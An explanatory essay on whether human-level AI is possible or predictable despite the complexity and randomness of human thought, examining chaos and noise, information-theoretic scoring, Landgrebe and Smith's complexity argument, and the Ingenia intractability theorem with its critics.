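# Can models predict human-level intelligence if human thought is complex and partly random?

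## What is to be predicted, and what would count as predicting it

Human-level machine intelligence, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is the ability of a machine to do most cognitive work at least as well as people do, though definitions differ on how much of the work and which people. Researchers have long argued about whether anyone can build such a machine, and forecasters argue about when. Some people try to settle both questions with an argument about human thought. Its premises are that human thought comes from an immensely complex and partly random system, and that no model can capture such a system, whether it is a set of equations or a program that has learned probabilities from data. The conclusion is that nobody can build a machine with human-level intelligence or, in a milder version, that nobody can foresee its arrival. Landgrebe and Smith (2022) defend the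 stronger version in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, where they argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons.

The answer depends a good deal on what is being predicted, which could be any of four things. The first is a single act, such as whether a particular juror will vote to acquit on Thursday. The second is the distribution of acts, meaning how often each possible act will occur, without saying which comes next. The third is an ability. An engineer wants a system that can do what people do, such as translate a contract or find the bug in a program, and people don't judge a translation by whether a particular translator would have chosen the same words. The fourth is the date when machines will reach that ability, which depends on laboratories, budgets and hardware at least as much as on brains.

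Weather and climate show how different these targets can be. Meteorologists can usually forecast the weather several days ahead, but their accuracy drops soon after. Climate scientists project average weather fifty years ahead, and the IPCC's *What is the Relationship between Climate Change and Weather?* (2007), an explainer from the United Nations' climate panel, describes this as a much easier problem. Slightly different starting conditions would change the day a storm arrives or the path it takes, but the region's average temperature and rainfall would be about the same. The panel compares this to human lifespans. Nobody can predict the age at which a particular man will die, but the panel could say with high confidence that the average age of death for men in industrialised countries was about 75.

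Predicting the ability and predicting its date also have parallels in weather forecasting. In a review of Landgrebe and Smith's book on the website Philosophie.ch, the philosopher Jonathan Simon points out that a model can generate hurricanes with the profile of real ones and still fail to predict where a current hurricane will make landfall. In his view, building AGI requires only another system with human-level intelligence, not a copy of a particular person. Heninger and Johnson (2023) note in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that short-range weather forecasts have improved along what looks like a straight line. Someone could have extended that line to guess when forecasts would reach a given accuracy, without being able to predict where any storm would be a month later.

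Success with one target carries over to the next more readily than failure does. Anyone who could predict every act could get the distribution by counting. Anyone who had the right probabilities for what a competent mathematician might write next, in every situation, could build a machine that does mathematics by drawing from them. But the distribution may still be predictable when single acts are not, and a machine might reach the same ability by some other route even if nobody can get the distribution right. A proof that the ability is impossible would also settle the forecast of when it will arrive, since there would be no date to predict, but uncertainty about the date does not settle whether the ability is possible.

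Climate is a relatively easy case, though, because its statistics are fairly stable or change for reasons that physicists understand. Heninger and Johnson describe harder chaotic systems. In some, the statistics themselves change unpredictably over time, and in others, the system settles into quite different patterns of behaviour depending on how it started. The distribution of outcomes in such systems can be as hard to forecast as a single event, and Landgrebe and Smith (2026) say in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that human behaviour is like this. *AI and World Models* (2026) takes the more moderate position that a theory of human behaviour would probably imply that people are unpredictable, but that theories of the social world can still allow for broad probability distributions of outcomes. The serious disagreement is about whether the distribution can be predicted, since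 hardly anyone argues that every act can be.

### Determinism, chaos and noise

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the state of everything in it at one instant. Nothing would be uncertain to it, he wrote, and it would see the future as clearly as the past. Laplace's picture joins determinism to predictability, but a system can be deterministic without being predictable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) defines a model as deterministic if a given state always leads to the same subsequent history. Predictability concerns what an observer with imperfect measurements can work out about that history.

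Chaos is the standard case of the first without much of the second. A chaotic system is deterministic, but tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially:

$$|x(t)-y(t)| \approx |x(0)-y(0)|\,e^{\lambda t}$$

Here x and y are two histories that begin almost together, and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the average rate at which they separate. The growth stops once the gap is as wide as the system allows. The Lyapunov time is the time a small error takes to grow by a fixed factor. By convention the factor is e, about 2.72, which makes the time 1/λ. Some writers use a factor of two and quote the time "per bit", since the observer loses one binary digit of information about the state each time the error doubles.

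A toy system called the logistic map illustrates the arithmetic. It starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 − x). Errors double at each step on average, so the Lyapunov time is one step per bit. Someone who knows the starting number to one part in a million can follow the sequence for about twenty steps, because twenty doublings turn an error of a millionth into an error of about one. Knowing the starting number a million times more precisely adds only about twenty more steps, which is what Heninger and Johnson mean by logarithmic returns to better measurement. After that, the observer can no longer predict individual values, but she can still say, for almost any starting number, that in the long run one third of the values will fall below 0.25.

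Forecasters can often know the long-run distribution of a chaotic system's outcomes even when they can't predict a particular outcome. Werndl (2009), in *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?*, distinguishes two ways a forecaster can fail. The possible outcomes may be too spread out for the accuracy she needs. More drastically, her knowledge of the starting state may no longer change the probability of any outcome. Even then, she can use the long-run distribution. Werndl reports that, for systems proven to be chaotic, mathematicians can typically prove that a natural distribution of this kind exists.

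The atmosphere may be harder to predict than the logistic map. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that in some fluids, with motion on many scales at once, forecasts cannot reach past a certain time, however much the initial measurement improves. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* quotes his abstract, which describes such systems as "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems". If a deterministic system can look random to everyone who measures it, a forecaster gains little by settling whether the brain's variability is truly random. She is concerned with noise, the variation that remains after she has held fixed everything she can measure or control. Noise may come from true chance, chaos, or unrecorded causes.

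How far ahead a forecast can reach also depends on what the forecaster knows at the start. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report in which errors doubled every five days. They used the known weather of 2020 to search for starting states from which an AI weather model would reproduce it. With those starting states, the model kept some skill past 30 days. This shows that such states exist, but it was not a forecast, because nobody knows how to find them in advance. Part of the gain was also specific to that model. The same starting states cut its error by 86% at ten days, but cut a second model's error by at most 21%.

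Complexity is different from noise. A complex system is one with many interacting, changing parts. (Landgrebe and Smith's definition is stricter; the review on Philosophie.ch lists seven properties, including chaos.) Complexity makes a good model hard to find, while noise limits how well even the best model can score. Someone who confuses the two can easily conclude that no good model exists because nobody has one yet.

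At least one estimate of what complexity rules out has been badly wrong. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier calculation that skilful weather forecasts from past records alone would need about 10^30 years of data. AI weather models now learn from about forty years of records and beat the best physics-based models on many common measures. The researchers argue that this is partly because the training data leave out the fast, small motions through which errors grow. The models learn the average effect of those motions on the large-scale weather, but not the error growth. The team ran four published versions of one model, Pangu-Weather. The version that steps forward 24 hours at a time stayed skilful for 9.3 days, while the version with one-hour steps, which behaves more like the real atmosphere when disturbed, stayed skilful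 for only 2.0 days. So a model can forecast the large scales better by ignoring detail. However, these models do poorly on extremes that have no precedent in their training data, and the researchers ask whether the missing detail is part of the reason.

### Scoring a model of one habit

Suppose a woman drinks tea on 80% of mornings and coffee on the others, with no pattern that an observer can find. The observer's best strategy is to guess "tea" every morning, which is right 80% of the time.

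To score probabilities instead of guesses, information theorists start from surprise. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of it, so rare outcomes surprise more. Tea, at 80%, carries 0.32 bits, and coffee, at 20%, carries 2.32. Entropy is the average surprise left in an outcome for someone who knows the true probabilities:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i = 0.8 \times 0.32 + 0.2 \times 2.32 \approx 0.72 \text{ bits}$$

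Cross-entropy is the average surprise for someone who relies on a model's probabilities, q, while the outcomes follow the true ones, p:

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 q_i$$

It equals the entropy plus a penalty for the model's mistakes. The penalty, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when q matches p. Four models of the woman's habit compare as follows.

| Probability the model gives to tea | Mornings it guesses right | Cross-entropy (bits) | Part due to the model's error (bits) |
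|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| 70% | 80% | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.72 | 0 |
| 99% | 80% | 1.34 | 0.62 |

The 70% model scores 0.76 bits, of which 0.04 is its own error and 0.72 is the woman's variability. The 80% model has the distribution exactly right and is still wrong one morning in five. Counting correct guesses does not distinguish the four models, because they all predict tea every day. It also hides that the 99% model does worse than a model that gives each drink 50%, which would score 1 bit. Later debates involve limits similar to the 0.72-bit floor, called the "noise ceiling" in studies of behaviour and the "irreducible loss" in work on language models.

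A machine with her habit would pick tea at random on 80% of mornings. It would agree with her on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of mornings, which makes it a worse predictor of her than the rule of always saying "tea", which is right on 80%. Yet someone who saw only the machine's record and hers, without names, could not tell which was hers. A test that requires agreement morning by morning would reject the machine, even though it imitates her better than the rule does.

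The figure of 0.72 bits depends on what the observer knows and on the woman's current habits. If she drinks coffee after every bad night and at no other time, an observer who knew how she had slept would face an entropy of zero. A claim that some behaviour is irreducibly random is therefore always a claim about what the observer could have known, and better instruments can overturn it. If her habits change and she drinks tea on half of her mornings, the entropy rises to 1 bit, and a model still set at 80% scores 1.32 bits. The extra 0.32 bits come from the model's error, not her randomness, so a model that keeps learning from her recent mornings can remove most of the excess, provided the habit changes slowly enough to leave a usable record.

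Being wrong one morning in five is therefore no evidence against a model, and the argument from human unpredictability needs two stronger premises. The first is that no model can capture human variability. This must be true of the distribution of behaviour as well as of single acts, and it must be true of the behaviour that ability depends on. *Chaos in Humans* (AI Impacts, 2023) calls the broader claim that human behaviour is unpredictable in general "clearly false", since people can predict some of it long in advance. The second premise is that human-level ability requires a model of that variability. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) sets out Landgrebe and Smith's reasoning in numbered steps. He finds this premise where they move from building an intelligence to emulating the brain (making a software copy of its behaviour), and from emulating the brain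 to predicting it, and he asks, "Why is prediction necessary for AGI?"

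## The argument that a complex system cannot be modelled

Alan Turing answered an early relative of this argument, which he called the argument from informality of behaviour, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Nobody can write rules for what a person should do in every situation. For example, a driver stops at a red light and goes at a green one, but a fault might light both at once, and a rule for that case will leave some other case uncovered. The objector reasons that people would be machines if they lived by a complete set of rules, and concludes that they are not machines because no such set exists.

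Turing replied that the objector had confused rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct are instructions that a person can know and act on, like stopping at a red light. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature applied to the human body, for example that a man squeaks if someone pinches him. People could be machines if laws of behaviour governed them, even if no one could write out their rules of conduct. Scientists look for such laws by observation, and Turing knew of no circumstances in which they could say they had searched enough to conclude that there were none. He also had a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict its reply to a number they had not tried. Failing to predict something by watching it therefore doesn't show that it isn't a machine.

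In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the AI research of his day, in which programmers tried to write human knowledge down as logical rules. He argued that people don't think by following such rules. Landgrebe and Smith summarise him as holding that a logically formulated thought is only the end product of a tiny part of what the mind does. *Computers will not acquire general intelligence, but may still rule the world* (Fjelland, 2024) describes Dreyfus's further argument that human-like intelligence needs a body, a childhood and cultural practice, and that a computer has none of these. It also reports the reply of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a leading AI textbook, that Dreyfus had shown only what rule-based systems without learning can't do. Later systems learn from data, so an argument against hand-written rules does not apply to them.

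Landgrebe and Smith think Dreyfus was right, but they want a conclusion that covers every kind of software, including kinds nobody has invented yet. They accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, so they don't deny that there are laws of behaviour in Turing's sense. But they claim that nobody can turn those laws into a usable model of the brain.

### The premises

Landgrebe and Smith label the steps of their argument. In shortened form they are:

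- **A1.** An AGI would need technology at least as intelligent as people.
- **A2.** The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human neurocognitive system (the brain and nervous system) in software.
- **B1.** To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that lets them predict its behaviour.
- **B2.** Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
- **B3.** The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
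- **B4.** So nobody can emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
- **C.** So AGI is impossible.

The conclusion follows from the premises. A1 comes directly from their definition of AGI, which a machine meets if its intelligence equals or exceeds a human being's, or if it copes with the problems of the human world about as adequately as people do. Neither condition mentions brains, which first appear in A2.

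For B2 and B3 everything depends on what "complex" means. Landgrebe and Smith list seven properties of complex systems.

| Property | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary change | Parts come and go, and new kinds of part appear | A language gains words that no earlier speaker used |
| Element-dependent interactions | Different parts interact in different ways | In a cell, an enzyme called a kinase moves a phosphate group from the fuel molecule ATP to a protein, and each of the three has its own role |
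| Force overlay | Several basic physical forces act together | Gravity pulls on a standing person's blood while electromagnetic forces drive the chemistry in her cells |
| Non-ergodicity | Averages over all possible states don't show what one system will do over time | A gambler who goes broke has to stop, so the average result of a thousand gamblers tonight is a poor guide to one gambler's next thousand nights |
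| Drivenness | A supply of energy keeps the system from settling down | An animal that eats stays warm, while a cup of coffee cools |
| Context-dependence | The border between the system and its surroundings keeps moving | Oxygen belongs to the air until someone breathes it in |
| Chaos | Small differences at the start grow into large ones | Two double pendulums released from almost the same position soon swing quite differently |

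Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", devices simple enough for an engineer to predict from physics and logic. They say that any one of the seven properties makes a system complex, and that organisms typically have all seven.

B2 rules out models that are both "synoptic" and "adequate". As Simon (2024) explains in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, a synoptic model is one that an engineer could use to build the system or part of it, or to emulate its behaviour. It is adequate if what she makes with it meets all of a stated set of requirements. The definition allows errors that don't affect those requirements, so adequacy depends on the job. A model that often gets wrong what one person will do next Thursday is inadequate for predicting that, but a model could be adequate for holding a conversation as well as people do even if it couldn't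 predict anyone's next sentence.

### Whether complexity rules out a model

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish three kinds of impossibility. A thing is technically impossible if today's technology can't produce it, and physically impossible if it would break a law of physics. A problem is mathematically impossible if mathematics alone rules out a solution. One of their examples is the halting problem, which asks for a program that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. No such program can exist. They mean B2 mainly in this mathematical sense.

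Landgrebe and Smith also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. They think the hope that new mathematics will allow a model of the mind is as empty as the hope that new physics will allow a machine to run forever. The new mathematics would have to be a greater advance than the invention of calculus. It would also prove Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg wrong, since according to Landgrebe and Smith, both physicists concluded that such an advance would never be possible.

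Rapaport objects that a perpetual motion machine would contradict well-established laws, whereas nobody has found a law that an AGI would break. Mathematicians prove that the halting problem is unsolvable by showing that a solution would lead to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable proof that complex systems cannot be modelled. They go through the known kinds of model, explain why each one fails, and infer that none could succeed. Rapaport is willing to suppose that no known method works, but it doesn't follow that no method could, and the opinions of two physicists don't prove it.

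He also notices that the book comes close to defining complex systems as those that nobody can model well enough to build reliable technology. On that definition B2 is trivially true, but in asserting B3 Landgrebe and Smith assume what they have to prove about the brain. If "complex" only means having the seven properties, B3 is much easier to accept, but B2 needs a proof.

The book contains one short deductive argument for B2. Every program is a combination of simple computable functions, and the computer that runs it is a logic system. Landgrebe and Smith infer that any model run on a computer is a model of a logic system, even when people use it to approximate something complex. Simon replies that they have confused what a model is with what it represents. A weather simulation is still a simulation of the atmosphere, even though it runs on predictable chips.

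A system with no exact solution can still be approximated well enough to be useful. There is no general formula for the paths of three bodies that attract one another by gravity, and these paths can be chaotic. Yet Simon points out that NASA landed a spacecraft on an asteroid 200 million miles away, collected samples and brought them home. He accepts that systems whose parts keep changing are harder to approximate than the solar system, and he grants B2 for the sake of argument in most of his discussion.

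Some practical evidence supports Landgrebe and Smith. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous reader's essay on their book, mentions a roundworm with only 302 neurons. Biologists had mapped all its neural connections and still couldn't model its behaviour. This is a good reason to expect that emulating a human brain would be extremely hard, but it doesn't show that the task is mathematically impossible.

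As for B3, the brain probably has most of the seven properties, although Simon says in his Philosophie.ch review that it is debatable how much chaos a healthy brain contains. Rapaport thinks the question should be whether thinking, rather than the whole brain, is complex, since the brain also controls heartbeat and breathing. He asks what turbulence, which the book often uses as an example, has to do with cognition. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the blood vessels supplying the neurons are full of turbulence, and that electric currents spread through the brain in patterns that share some characteristics of turbulence. The point about blood is weak, because the air that cools a computer can also be turbulent, and nobody has to model that air to know what the computer will calculate. The point about currents is better, because neurons signal electrically, but someone would still have to show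 that intelligence depends on the fine detail of those patterns.

### Building a system without predicting it

B1 connects the difficulty of predicting a brain to the difficulty of building one. Landgrebe and Smith defend it by arguing that engineers can build a device to given requirements only if they have a mathematical model that predicts the device will meet them.

Engineers often build machines without a full mathematical analysis of the physical processes inside them. Rapaport gives steam engines and computers as examples. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that engineers can test a machine by non-mathematical methods, and that nobody has a mathematical model of how tyres slow a car by friction. It is hard to see why building an AGI would require a full mathematical model when making tyres doesn't.

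Turing's number program showed that a system can be easy to build but hard to predict from outside. Simon makes a similar point with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few rules about their neighbours. Even someone who knows the rules has to run the program to see what it will do.

Simon's main objection, which he illustrated with his hurricane comparison, is that "emulation" can mean either copying one particular system or producing another of the same type. If engineers want to copy a particular woman's brain, B1 is plausible, because a copy that soon behaved differently from her would be a failure. But A2 is false, because an AGI doesn't have to be a copy of anyone. If they only want another system of her type, A2 is easier to believe, but B1 loses its support, because they don't have to predict what she or anyone else will do. Landgrebe and Smith need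 a single meaning that makes both premises true.

Simon admits that this doesn't prove that anyone can build a new system of the right type, since engineers might still need an adequate and synoptic model of something complex to do so. But he adds that a system with human-level intelligence need not be as complex as a human being.

Landgrebe and Smith could make the weaker claim that human intelligence depends on the brain's complexity and that any machine to match it must also have the seven properties. In the Philosophie.ch review, Simon answers that digital systems can have them. An artificial neural network's parameters change throughout training. Training isn't ergodic, because it can get stuck around one solution and never reach better ones. It can also be chaotic when a slight difference decides which solution it ends up near. Different kinds of layer do different jobs, and a mechanism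 called attention lets the network take context into account.

Drivenness and force overlay are harder to find in software. Simon says that the Game of Life arguably has both if we count the energy and forces inside the simulation, but Landgrebe and Smith have no obvious reason to count them. For those who require physical energy and forces, he adds the example of neural organoids, which are programmable assemblies of living nerve cells.

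Landgrebe and Smith reply that a computer remains a logic system whatever it runs. Its output may resemble a complex system's to some extent, just as the simple rules of Penrose tiling produce a pattern that never repeats, but they argue that this doesn't make the computer a complex system. They may be right. But their own definition of AGI includes any machine that copes with problems about as well as people do, and how well a machine copes depends on its output. To rule out AGI, they would have to show that a logic system's output can never be good enough, and calling a computer a logic system doesn't show this.

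### How good a model has to be

In 2021, before the book, Landgrebe and Smith argued that the output could never be good enough. In their view, people cope with complex systems, including the weather, markets and one another, but a computer can only work from models, and no model of those systems is adequate. Simon reconstructs this as an argument that human intelligence can't be computation, and replies with a dilemma about the word "cope".

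People don't cope with hurricanes and stock markets as well as someone with adequate and synoptic models of them would, because hurricanes and crashes regularly surprise them. They get by on rough and often mistaken expectations. If that counts as coping, a computer might cope with rough models too. Simon notes in the Philosophie.ch review that computer models, though imperfect, are the best tools people have for coping with hurricanes.

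Landgrebe and Smith deny that they made the argument in Simon's form. They agree that it has a flaw and leave it to him to fix. They still say that people evolved to cope with constant variation, and that nobody can engineer a machine to look after young children in a playground or answer a heckler with a witty remark. These predictions about machines might turn out to be true, but they don't follow from the mathematics of complex systems without some version of the coping argument.

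Rapaport reaches a similar conclusion by asking how well people perform. Human drivers have accidents, so a self-driving car could be an improvement if it had fewer serious ones, even if some were of a new kind. People also miss puns and respond badly in emergencies. Human intelligence covers a range, and an AGI only has to fall within it. Rapaport also distinguishes simulation, which gets the same results by any method, from emulation, which gets them by the same procedure. He thinks most AI researchers aim for simulation.

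He also suggests that a complete model might be worse than a partial one. Someone flying a hot-air balloon needs to know the temperature and pressure of the gas, and a list of what every atom is doing would only distract them. Any mind that has to act in time must ignore most of what is happening around it, so an AGI, like people, might have to work from partial models.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that they never asked for perfection. They say nobody knows how to emulate even a foraging parrot at any level of exactness, because mathematical models capture regularities and complex systems behave irregularly. Rapaport's reading has some basis, since he quotes a passage in which they say that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for an AGI that replaces people in complex tasks. If they now mean that no model of a complex system is useful, their claim is too strong, because weather forecasts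 are useful for days ahead. *Reality cannot be turned into mathematics* makes the more cautious claim that mathematics will only ever give predictive models of small portions of reality. That leaves open whether those portions include enough for a machine to do what people do.

Not all the critics reject the book's main conclusion, that AGI is impossible. Fjelland accepts it in his contribution to a 2024 symposium on the book in the journal *Cosmos + Taxis* (*C+T* 12:5+6). He is impressed by Landgrebe and Smith's example of a pause in conversation. The right length depends on whether the occasion is a memorial dinner or a cocktail party, on the other person's standing, and on whether she has just looked at her phone. He concludes that no computer will ever fully master language, because even small talk involves many complex systems at once. The example shows how much a good speaker takes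 into account, but it is open to Rapaport's objection because people misjudge pauses too.

Fjelland disagrees with the book's title, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. He thinks machines could come to dominate people's lives without general intelligence, because people lose the skills they hand over to machines. One of his examples is an airline captain who had to take the controls when the autopilot disengaged. The captain pulled the lever when he should have pushed it, and all 49 people on board died.

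### Large language models and the claim that only emulation would do

ChatGPT appeared in the same week as the first edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book. According to the publisher's summary of the second edition (2025), the core argument is unchanged, and they now apply it to large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar systems. These programs learn from vast amounts of text to produce likely continuations of the text they are given.

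Landgrebe and Smith regard a model like ChatGPT as one very long equation with billions of parameters. They say it is complicated but not complex, and that it is a logic system like any other program. They count behaviour as intelligent only if it deals suitably with a new kind of situation, suddenly and without trial and error. They think ChatGPT can't do this because it can only respond to prompts about what is in its training material. They therefore class it as narrow AI, however many subjects it covers.

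The argument depends heavily on what they count as new. A user may ask a question that combines familiar subjects in a way nobody has before, and it isn't obvious whether that is a new situation or a rearrangement of old ones. In 2023, Astral Codex Ten's reviewer took language models as evidence against the book because they had mastered syntax and were making progress on meaning.

Nobody built these models by emulating a human brain. If one of them, or a similar program, came to do most cognitive work as well as people, it would refute A2, the claim that AGI requires such emulation, even if B1, B2 and B3 were all true. The argument therefore rests mainly on A2. Landgrebe and Smith may be right that nobody will ever emulate a brain in software, but without A2 it doesn't follow that AGI is impossible. Rapaport compares them to someone who argues that people can't reach the moon because the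 only way there is by ladder and no ladder is long enough.

Landgrebe and Smith consider other routes to AGI and reject them, but they accept that A2 fails for particular abilities. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, played Go better than people without emulating a human player's brain. They call this a stunning achievement and attribute it to the game's fixed rules and confined setting. They believe that such methods won't extend to the open world. The evidence for or against that belief is the record of systems that work without emulating anyone.

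## The argument that human behaviour cannot be learned from data

Most systems that work without emulating a person's brain, including language models, learn from examples. A sceptic can therefore argue, without appealing to how brains work, that no system could learn human-like behaviour from a record of what people do. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved this mathematically in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*.

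They grant more than Landgrebe and Smith do. They assume that thinking is a kind of computation, so a program that behaves as people do could exist. They imagine an engineer with perfect data, so noise plays no part in their argument. But they deny that the engineer could find the program in a realistic amount of time.

### Intractable problems

Computer scientists judge the difficulty of a problem by how fast the work grows with the problem's size, n. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n². It is intractable if no method does, for example if every method needs about 2ⁿ steps. When n is 100, a computer that takes a billion steps a second would finish n² (10,000) steps in a hundred-thousandth of a second but would need about 40 trillion years to finish 2ⁿ steps.

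Proofs of intractability usually depend on an assumption. Mathematicians show that a problem is "NP-hard", which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. Ruling out fast methods that make random choices requires a slightly stronger assumption, which is also widely believed. Even if these assumptions hold, NP-hardness only means that no method is fast on every case of a problem, and many individual cases may be easy.

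### What the engineer has to learn

Van Rooij and colleagues call their imaginary engineer Dr Ingenia and the task AI-by-Learning. Ingenia draws samples, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The researchers write both as strings of 0s and 1s, and n is the length of the string that describes the situation. From the samples, Ingenia has to produce a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

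$$\Pr_{s}\left[A(s)\in B_s\right] \ \ge\ \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon(n)$$

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s is the set that people might show in situation s, so the fraction is the success rate of a random guess. The margin ε(n) may be tiny and may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible replies to a message and a person might send any of 50 of them. A random guess would be human-like 5% of the time. If n is 100 and the margin is 1/n², Ingenia's program needs to give a human-like reply only 5.01% of the time. This is easier than predicting the distribution of acts, because the program doesn't have to get the frequencies right. Ingenia can also use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and the method may fail on most attempts.

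### The proof

The proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver can see many strings of n digits, each labelled 0 or 1, and knows that one of two things is true. Either some fast program of size at most k gets every label right, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which is true.

The puzzle is intractable even though the two cases are very different. A short program can produce labels that look like coin tosses to anyone who doesn't know the program, and there are about 2ᵏ programs of k binary digits to try. The intractability follows from a proof that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara published in 2022.

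Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction. If Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning, anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set the limit K equal to k.
2. Run Ingenia's method many times, since any one run may fail, and keep the programs it produces.
3. Test each program on fresh examples and pick the most accurate.
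4. If it clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, at least one of the runs will almost certainly produce a program that beats chance. If no program of that size beats chance, a candidate could pass the test only by luck, which is very unlikely with enough fresh examples. All four steps are fast, so Perfect-vs-Chance would have a fast solution. Since it doesn't have one, Ingenia's method can't exist. The researchers call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

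### Decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues think that real engineers are worse off than Ingenia, because they train their systems on messy data from the internet. They conclude that any system built in the next few decades is extremely unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and that AGI is not inevitable. They describe present systems as "decoys", which look human-like but don't approximate human behaviour. They argue that these systems will be "wrong in exponentially many situations" however much they improve, and that people who find them human-like haven't tested them hard enough.

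They apply the same argument to single capacities such as language and reasoning, because each has to cope with an unlimited range of situations. They also do not think engineers could get round the theorem by learning the parts of human thought separately. Learning the parts and joining them quickly would be a fast way to learn the whole, which the theorem rules out.

The theorem looks strong because it applies even to systems that only have to match human behaviour better than chance, but that low standard also makes the claim about present systems hard to believe. A random string of words is almost never something a person would say, whereas language models regularly write sentences that people might say, so they do far better than chance by the theorem's own measure. Strict tests may well show that the models differ from people in important ways, as several cited by van Rooij and colleagues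 did, but a system can differ from people in these ways and still easily do better than chance.

Proponents of the argument could answer that success in simple situations doesn't count, since they accept that the problem may be solvable when n is small. But the theorem gives no value of n above which learning becomes hopeless, and people also deal only with situations of limited size.

### Which distribution the proof is about

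In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024) finds a more basic mistake in the first of the four steps. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the task, Ingenia's samples come from human behaviour. In their proof, the samples come from the puzzle's distribution, which can be any that a computer can sample quickly, but they use the same letter for both distributions. A method that learns from human behaviour might fail on the puzzle's strings, so having one wouldn't necessarily let Ingenia solve the puzzle.

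The proof does work if Ingenia's method has to succeed on every distribution, and Guerzhoy notes that the appendix defines the task this way. But that task isn't specific to people. The theorem then shows only that some rules are quick to follow but can't be learned quickly from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

Human behaviour isn't an arbitrary distribution. Chess players make legal moves, for example, so someone learning to imitate them can rule out most conceivable distributions before seeing any games. Guerzhoy compares overlooking this to a mistake about SAT, an NP-hard problem that asks whether any choice of true or false for a set of variables meets a list of conditions. A host might want to know whether any guest list satisfies conditions like "invite Ann or don't invite Bob". No known method is fast for every set of conditions, but there is a method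 that is always fast when each condition mentions at most two guests. The fact that SAT is NP-hard therefore doesn't show that the host's own problem is hard.

He also points out that nothing in the mathematics describes human behaviour, so "image recognition in ImageNet" could replace "AGI" throughout. The proof would then imply that no machine could learn to classify ImageNet's large collection of labelled photographs, but a neural network learned to do this in 2012.

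Guerzhoy's simpler example is learning to tell images with an average brightness below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255, from brighter ones. A computer can learn this quickly however large the images are, but the proof would rule it out too. Van Rooij and colleagues might object to the ImageNet example because ImageNet is a fixed task and their theorem concerns what happens as situations grow, but that objection wouldn't apply to the brightness example.

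The theorem therefore doesn't give a lower bound on the difficulty of learning from people. Van Rooij and colleagues made Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's by supplying perfect data and setting a low standard for success. But they also made it harder by requiring success on distributions that no human produces, and they haven't shown that the task is easier overall.

Guerzhoy considers one defence that he finds in the paper and in a post by van Rooij on X. According to this defence, the theorem covers only distributions that a computer can sample in a reasonable time. He replies that this restriction excludes too little. A computer can quickly produce nonsense that no person would write, as well as the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody knows a practical way to recover it.

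### What a repaired proof would need

A proof that human behaviour cannot be learned from data would need a mathematical definition of "human-like", because nobody can connect an NP-hard problem to human behaviour without defining that behaviour exactly. Nobody has given such a definition, though Guerzhoy doesn't say it is impossible.

Someone might argue that human behaviour is unlearnable without defining all of it, by finding one part that cannot be learned. People can follow algorithms, so perhaps the record of human behaviour contains the results of every possible algorithm, including ones that no learner could work out. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because their working memory is small. They use pen and paper, and if the data includes their written steps, the algorithm may be much easier to learn. Removing those steps may make the task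 impossible, but only because it hides what the learner needed. People may also mostly follow algorithms that somebody has already written down, so a learner could find the code in its training data.

A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others before it has seen any data. No method is best on every problem, but a method can be very good at problems that suit its bias. Convolutional networks, which succeeded on ImageNet, apply the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture, which works well because an edge or an eye can appear anywhere. The Dutch website Neerlandistiek (2024) reports that van Rooij presented the theorem in a talk as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Engineers make such assumptions whenever they choose a network to suit their data.

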